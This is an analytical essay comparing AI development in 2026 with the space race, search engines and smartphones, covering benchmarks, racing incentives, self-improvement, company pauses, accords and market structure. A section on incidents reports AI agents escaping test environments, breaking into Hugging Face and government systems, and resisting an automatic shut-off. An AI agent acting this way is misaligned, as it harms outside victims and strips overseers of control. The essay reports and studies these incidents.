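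ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, stopped being a distant goal just as quickly. It consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best AI model scored about 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day in September. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes each puzzle to the model and returns its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". In its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

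Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. A customer who buys the whole system may not care which part of it stores the earlier moves, but a researcher studying how well the model itself adapts to something new will care a great deal. Judging whether a crewed Moon landing had been achieved did not require a choice of this kind, because nobody argued that the rocket's contribution should count against it.

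Even a perfect score under agreed conditions would not have settled whether Astra was AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote Chollet's view that AGI will exist once it is "outright impossible" to create tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI. To show that, people would have to try repeatedly to write such a test and fail, and it is unclear how many failures would be enough. In September, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported under the headline *AGI has arrived* (2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI.

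### Is there anything to win?

Arbel and Tokson argue that military competition in AI has no end short of war or surrender. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

They also argue that leads in AI do not last, because a leader's progress can help its competitors catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a competitor's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, using about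 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Knowledge does not always spread this quickly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because copying these technologies takes skills that are hard to write down, as well as factories. This exception weakens their case somewhat, since AI companies need the chips those machines make.

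A race without a finish line can still have a winner. The search engine market had no finish line, and Google has led it for about two decades. Arbel and Tokson's argument therefore depends on their other claim, that AI has few of the network effects that protect a leader. In a Mint column, the director of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, does not rely on the finish line alone and says a race also needs a large prize that later finishers cannot get. The director argues that AI has neither and calls AGI "a moving horizon".

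Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the opposing view more seriously. They agree that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why there is no race for GDP. The only such goal they find for AI is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. But they doubt that any one improvement would provide it. For example, a country with level 30 AI might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29.

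The finish line may be a gap between two countries, so it moves whenever the country behind improves. That country can also close the gap by stealing the leader's AI model. Security specialists rank defences against such theft on a five-level scale, and only the highest level would stop a determined and well-funded state. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, most specialists put AI companies at level two or three.

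Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a game between two states. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Adding the danger of a catastrophe lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice because 1 is more than 0. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and they are unsure whether a state should race even if its rival is certain to race. The payoffs of 4 and 0 also depend on the winner being able to dominate the loser. If it cannot, a state loses much less by holding back, so doubts about whether winning brings dominance may weaken the case for racing more than warnings that both sides would suffer.

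Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Electricity, cars and computers improved gradually. Their inventors got rich, but every developed country now has all three, and having them first did not let any country dominate the others. A country two years behind in such a technology has a slightly worse version. With nuclear weapons, however, a country either had them or did not, and there was no "slightly-worse-nuke that can only destroy half a city".

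Alexander thinks AI will advance gradually in most plausible futures. He accuses some people of inconsistency for dismissing the dangers because they see AI as just another technology, then refusing to slow down because the country must win. This is a good objection to anyone who holds both views, but a technology can advance gradually overall and still matter suddenly in one use. An AI system only slightly better than its competitors might be the first that can hack a particular bank or power grid.

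Nuclear weapons are also a mixed example of winning a race permanently. The United States had a monopoly on them for four years but never turned it into lasting control over the Soviet Union.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI even as a goal for researchers. They argue that the familiar term hides disagreement about what people are trying to build, and that it lets companies present goals chosen for profit as science. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, chosen with the people who will use the results. For example, a hospital could define how well a system must read X-rays, so its developers would know when they had finished.

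They consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better, for example by dividing it into levels of performance and generality. They answer that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word has attracted too much hype for a careful definition to fix the problem. Their advice is persuasive for a university department but less helpful to a government that fears a rival will build something decisive, whatever researchers call it.

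### Self-improvement as a threshold

These arguments would be much weaker if AI sped up its own development so quickly that a small lead became an enormous one. Alexander accepts that this would create a real race. In the extreme case, he writes, people could go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake up to find it had fusion power and starships.

Whether recursive self-improvement has this effect depends on how long each further advance takes. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and the first doubling of AI capability takes a year. The table shows how many times more capable the leader's AI is than the follower's each time the leader completes a doubling.

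| Time needed for each later doubling | After one doubling | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Always a year | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Half as long again as the one before | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If AI's help is what keeps progress going, AI improves itself in all three cases, but the leader pulls away only in the top row. There, the leader's capability would in theory become infinite after two years, by which time the follower would have doubled its own only twice. In practice, the leader would run into limits such as a shortage of chips or electricity, and the follower would reach the same limits six months later. The leader would therefore gain a lasting advantage only if it could use those six months to stop the follower from catching up.

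Arbel and Tokson doubt that the top row is realistic. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and AI developers have so far needed ever larger increases in computing power to get similar improvements. They expect hardware and electricity to become the bottleneck, and think China may have the advantage there. In 2024 China added generating capacity equal to roughly a third of the entire American grid's, a large amount for one year, but Arbel and Tokson overstate the advantage by writing that it added more than the whole grid has.

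The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and tools in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Rendall and colleagues also think its early stages may already be visible, because AI does so much of the programming.

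Writing code is only part of research, however. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

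None of this shows directly whether progress is speeding up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. METR estimated that since 2024 it had doubled about every three months, while later estimates by other organisations are closer to four. Epoch's index of AI capabilities has also risen faster since early 2024, but at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year.

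Progress therefore seems to have sped up once, around 2024, but the time needed for each advance has not kept shrinking as it does in the top row. This is weak evidence about the future because METR considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and the best models have probably passed that point. A developer could also be close to the steepest part of the curve and still see ordinary progress, since that part would come last.

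If such a threshold exists, it may be bad to reach it first. Alexander points out that a developer would have no time to correct a system that rewrote itself many times in one night. Rendall and colleagues fear that a country could lose control of the superintelligence it built, and that a rival who saw it coming might risk war to prevent it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. But the country would have to know how far ahead it was and how close the threshold was, and rivals in a race hide both.

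### No moment to stop

Earlier models of races suggest that developers take more risks when a large prize is close than when it is far away. When the finish is unknown, their behaviour depends on how close they believe the prize is. In Han and colleagues' short race, the prize was worth 100 per step. A developer who thinks that every step has a 1% chance of reaching a threshold worth 10,000 has the same expected prize per step, even if no threshold exists. If the developer thinks the chance is one in a million, the expected prize is only 0.01 per step.

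Two equally sensible companies could therefore take very different risks because they disagree about the threshold, and neither can test its belief. Several years without finding the threshold would not prove the more hurried company wrong, since the threshold could still be one step away.

A known deadline also helped NASA plan for trouble. Webb could ask for two years to be added to the target date, and after the Apollo 1 fire everyone could see how much time was left. After the landing, the government could cancel later missions. An AI company has no deadline against which to measure its spare time, and its investors wouldn't expect it to slow down after any particular achievement.

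But a company can also lose less by pausing when a race has no finish. A country that reached the Moon second could never become the first, while an AI company that misses one release can lead again with the next. For example, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September 2026 after safety incidents and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It had to decide on its own when to pause and for how long, and its competitors did not have to pause too.

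### Rules without a trigger

A law needs a condition that officials can check. A treaty that banned AGI would leave each government to decide whether its own systems qualified, and the history of OpenAI's contract suggests that this would work badly. Lawmakers have therefore chosen other triggers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. President Biden's order, which President Trump revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26.

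These thresholds are easy to state, and a developer can estimate in advance whether a model will cross them. But they measure the computing power that went into a model, not what the model can do. As methods improve, developers can get the same dangerous ability from less computing power, so officials have to keep revising the thresholds.

A company can also set a threshold for one particular danger. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later, with restricted access to its cyberattack abilities. Such a threshold is far more useful than AGI as a finish line, because it is defined by the harm that people want to prevent. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided what would follow.

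Governments had the same problem with search engines and smartphones, where no single event marked the time to act. American antitrust cases took many years. The EU later began counting users to decide when to act, which is much quicker. That would not work for the most dangerous AI, because a model can do serious harm while only its developer has access to it.

### Who can claim to have won?

In a race without a finish, a politician can claim to be winning and warn of defeat at the same time. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else. The race to the Moon ended with the first landing, so President Johnson could not have claimed victory in 1965, when the United States had spent billions of dollars on Apollo but had not landed anyone. After 1969, his successors could not have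 kept asking for money to land the first man.

Companies can also choose when to say they have reached AGI. Fletcher and Khan describe the companies' definitions of AGI as political instruments that draw attention to each company's strengths. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that a kind of AGI may already exist, because Claude's programming is comparable to that of the company's best engineers. Google could make a similar claim about cognitive tasks, and neither company would have to disprove the other's claim.

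In search and smartphones, outsiders could at least check such claims against the number of queries or phones sold. These figures showed who was ahead and for how long, though they did not end the competition. Outsiders can also count AI companies' customers and revenue. A government that wants to know whether its country is ahead in military AI has much less evidence, because the most important systems are secret and a rival has good reasons to exaggerate or hide what its systems can do.

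## How well each comparison fits AI in 2026

Even without a finish line, AI development can resemble an earlier technology race in how people respond to accidents, how rivals agree on rules and how many companies survive. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Some of the three comparisons fit these events better than others.

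### Agents in other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or using websites, without asking a person about each step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

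According to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic and Meta also confirmed that models had escaped from test environments. An OpenAI agent got into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics in June, but Australians first heard about it from their prime minister on 23 September. OpenAI agents also entered US government websites and leaked users' images. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents went further than independent evaluators thought acceptable. These cases range from ignoring a restriction to escaping a test environment, so the count doesn't show how many caused harm.

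NASA knew about the Apollo 1 fire within seconds, whereas OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had made the attack public. This is a serious difference because a company can't start responding to an accident until it notices it.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. On 20 September, an automatic shut-off failed and engineers needed more than two hours to stop a model. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over what the law firm TLT (2026) calls alignment failures.

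Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

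| | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA after Apollo 1 | Flights with crews | 20 months | Uncrewed test flights |
| Soviet programme after Soyuz 1 | Flights with crews | 18 months | Uncrewed test flights |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | Sales of existing models |
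| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales and releases of other models |

The AI companies' pauses were far shorter, but even a short pause can cut into a company's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead unless its rivals slow down too.

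Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company has given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released new models in September and November while calling for a slower pace, and that nobody outside the company saw its original schedule. One partial check is that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October in its stock market listing prospectus, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus.

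METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety research groups, published reports about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board took about ten weeks to report on the Apollo 1 fire. But METR and Redwood cannot order a company to change anything, whereas the Senate could question NASA's administrator in public about the Board's findings, and Congress controlled his budget.

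Before the Apollo fire, NASA's managers did not see the danger. AI executives discuss the dangers of their technology in public, and many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In this respect, the companies are more like the Soviet managers who knew that Soyuz had failed its tests, although OpenAI shelved its release, while the Soviet managers went ahead with the launch.

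Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. After Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised the same. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals also copy Anthropic's speed, and that the practices they copy are far from adequate. He adds that recruits may praise a safety practice partly because they want the job. Apple's phone lock spread to other companies' phones only after legislators stepped in, so good practices in AI may also need legislation to spread.

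### Who pays for the damage?

The Apollo and Soyuz crews knew spaceflight was dangerous and chose to fly. Owners of the Galaxy Note 7 had not accepted the risk of fire, but they could return the phone. Hugging Face and the Australian government could not have protected themselves by buying their AI from someone else. A company can therefore cause this kind of damage without losing the customers whose complaints would normally make it more careful.

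No one is known to have died in these incidents. But the people harmed may find it hard to get compensation, because AI has no equivalent of the Liability Convention's no-fault rule for damage on the ground. In December 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, an initiative of King Charles III. Under one of the principles, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

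This is a weaker standard, because the companies could argue that they did not foresee what their agents would do. The principles are also not meant to become regulation. A revised EU directive goes further. It lets people claim compensation for damage from defective software sold after 9 December 2026 without proving that the maker was careless. But it covers only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

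### Promises without a common inspector

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists what the companies agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them out of other people's systems
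- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the rest

The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and does not specify a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different tests and both claim to comply. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

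The accord may have some legal force because the companies made their promises in public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke its promises. But the FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that had promised little and kept its word.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies based it on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, but the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency oversees it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft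 executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Unless the law requires membership, a company could leave the new body as soon as its standards became expensive to meet.

Some officials think the companies want rules that will protect them from competition. Fladgate reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned of "moat digging" after Amodei asked for a limited antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's later legislative proposals because audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. His objection is strongest for small companies that adapt existing models for business customers, and weaker for companies whose models are as dangerous as the largest ones, since the harm doesn't depend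 on the developer's size.

California and the EU have binding rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which they could easily pay. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. These laws are more like the rules for search engines and app stores than like a treaty, because each government sets the terms for doing business in its own territory.

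Congress had passed no comparable law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace. In November, he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait that exempts safety research, so the company has to decide which of its own projects qualify.

### Why the space treaties are hard to repeat

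The Outer Space Treaty depended on agreement between two governments that could track each other's rockets and lost little by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. The United States and China are in a similar position in some ways. Jason Furman told the Harvard Gazette that he found sincere concern about AI safety in China in May 2026, and that the two countries have an enormous common interest as well as conflicting ones.

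In November, before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their governments' new dialogue would cover how to test advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement, in writing, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

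An unwritten agreement can have some value. In 1963, Soviet and American diplomats only stated their intentions, and a United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit followed within a month. Each side could detect the other's launches, but an AI weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other.

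Much of AI development is equally hard to observe. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and a government may be able to estimate how many chips it contains, but it cannot easily tell what the chips are doing. A modern AI chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, so 100,000 of them would need about 29 days to do the 10^26 calculations that were the threshold in President Biden's order. A company could do this and use the same data centre to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. The finished model is also easy to hide. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte portable drive.

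Inspectors inside the companies could see much more. Anthropic says its outside evaluators have access similar to that of employees. This kind of access may work within one country, but inspections between China and the United States would require each to show a rival the technology it most wants to protect. Engineers planning a joint Moon flight in the 1960s would have faced the same problem, and that plan failed.

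Private companies also have far more to lose now. The space treaty did not threaten AT&T's satellite business, so the company could accept it, but a limit on AI models' capability would restrict the main product of several very large companies. OpenAI's leaders have nevertheless called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people. Such a limit would be as hard to define in a treaty as AGI is.

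The incidents of 2026 have weakened one argument against an early agreement. In January, Simon Chesterman thought AI had nothing comparable to the evidence of harm that governments had about nuclear weapons. Governments now have evidence that AI agents can attack outsiders, although it is much weaker evidence of harm than Hiroshima was. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, so the incidents have not yet persuaded him to accept binding international rules.

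### Can customers leave?

Furman argues that AI may not end up like search or social networking, because chatbots have weak network effects and switching is "so far relatively easy". He also compares better AI models to faster cars. A racing driver will pay for a car that can do 500 miles an hour instead of 100, but the difference doesn't matter to anyone else. If most customers can manage with a cheaper model and competitors can copy what they need to build one, prices will fall. Investors could then lose a lot of money even if AI makes the economy more productive.

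Recent results support Furman's argument. On the benchmarks described earlier, the lead passed from Anthropic to OpenAI and back to Anthropic between July and September 2026. In search, no company overtook Google after 2009. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, though standard tests may miss weaknesses that customers would notice.

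These changes in the lead were between OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both already ahead of other companies. They show that the two compete hard, but not that a newcomer could catch up with them.

User numbers are harder to interpret. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, twice as many as in February. Google said the same month that its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 400 million in May. The figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who use an app less than once a week. Still, Gemini grew quickly while ChatGPT was also growing, which would be unlikely if people could use only one.

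An AI company can also earn a lot without having the most users. Anthropic says its annualised revenue, which comes mostly from businesses, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. In search, by contrast, the company with the most users also earned more from each query.

### Money, defaults and memory

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If costs keep growing at that rate for five years, they will be about 80 times as high, and very few companies will be able to afford them.

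Fast copying could leave the market with a few large companies, even though none of them stays ahead for long. Suppose a company spends $6 billion to train a model and keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to run it. It needs $12 billion in sales to recover the training cost. If rivals take a year to offer something as good, it has to sell $1 billion a month to recover that cost before they catch up. If they take three months, it has to sell $4 billion a month, which only a company with an enormous customer base could do.

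Default settings could favour companies that already own other products. Google includes Gemini in Android and its search engine, Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Windows, and Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's models for Siri. Default agreements helped Google keep its monopoly in search, and many people may likewise use whatever assistant comes with their phone. An American court has limited Google's default agreements for Gemini to a year, but Google can still put Gemini in its own products.

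Assistants also store information about their users. A person who changes search engines loses very little, but an assistant may remember months of conversations about someone's health or work. A company that has connected an AI system to its files has to repeat the security checks if it changes supplier. Anthropic lets people import what another assistant remembers about them, which makes it easier to switch to Claude. If other companies refuse to export this information, or make it hard to use elsewhere, Furman's "so far" could prove an important qualification.

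### How long a discovery stays exclusive

Diffusion, the spread of technology from its first developer to others, makes being first less valuable. Arbel and Tokson describe how Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and published it in 2017. OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek later built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's freely available Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1 so good. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and spies may steal more.

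Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead may be long enough to matter in a cyberattack, but it is much shorter than the time Google has led in search. The first company to make a discovery can gain a lasting advantage only if it uses those months to get something harder to copy, such as customers who do not want to leave.

Fast diffusion also makes it harder to restore safety after a mistake. Unlike Samsung, which could recall its phones, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

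Chip-making shows that a lead can last when rivals need more than knowledge to catch up. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet light machines that manufacturers need to make the most advanced chips. A rival would need thousands of specialised parts and years of practice in making them work together. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could produce the light but had not yet used it to make a working chip.

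AI developers depend on these chips, so chip suppliers may hold the most durable market power in AI. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use, and many programmers have written software for its CUDA platform. A new chip therefore faces some of the same difficulties as a new phone operating system with few apps. Governments can also use control of chip-making to keep a rival behind for longer. The National reports that the Netherlands opposes a new American measure to restrict China's access to chips, so this control depends partly on allies whose companies lose sales.

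### Rating the comparisons

The ratings below reflect the evidence up to early December 2026.

| | Safety | Rules | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space race | Partial fit. Developers pause after accidents, as both space programmes did, but for weeks instead of many months, and the harm falls on outsiders. | Weak fit. Two governments again have reasons to agree, but neither can see what the other's AI developers are doing. | Poor fit. One government paid for Apollo, while AI companies depend mainly on investors and customers. |
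| Search engines | Good fit. Google and Microsoft released chatbots despite internal warnings, and search results could also hurt people who never used the service. | Good fit. Companies grew quickly while courts and legislators took years to respond. | Partial fit. Defaults and large budgets help the leaders, but people can easily use several assistants and the lead changes often. |
| Smartphones | Weak fit. Owners of a dangerous phone could return it, but a victim of an AI agent may have no dealings with its developer. | Partial fit. AI companies write many of their own rules, as Apple and Google did for their app stores, but they do not yet control each other's access to customers. | Fairly good fit. High costs may leave room for only a few companies, but more than one can survive. |
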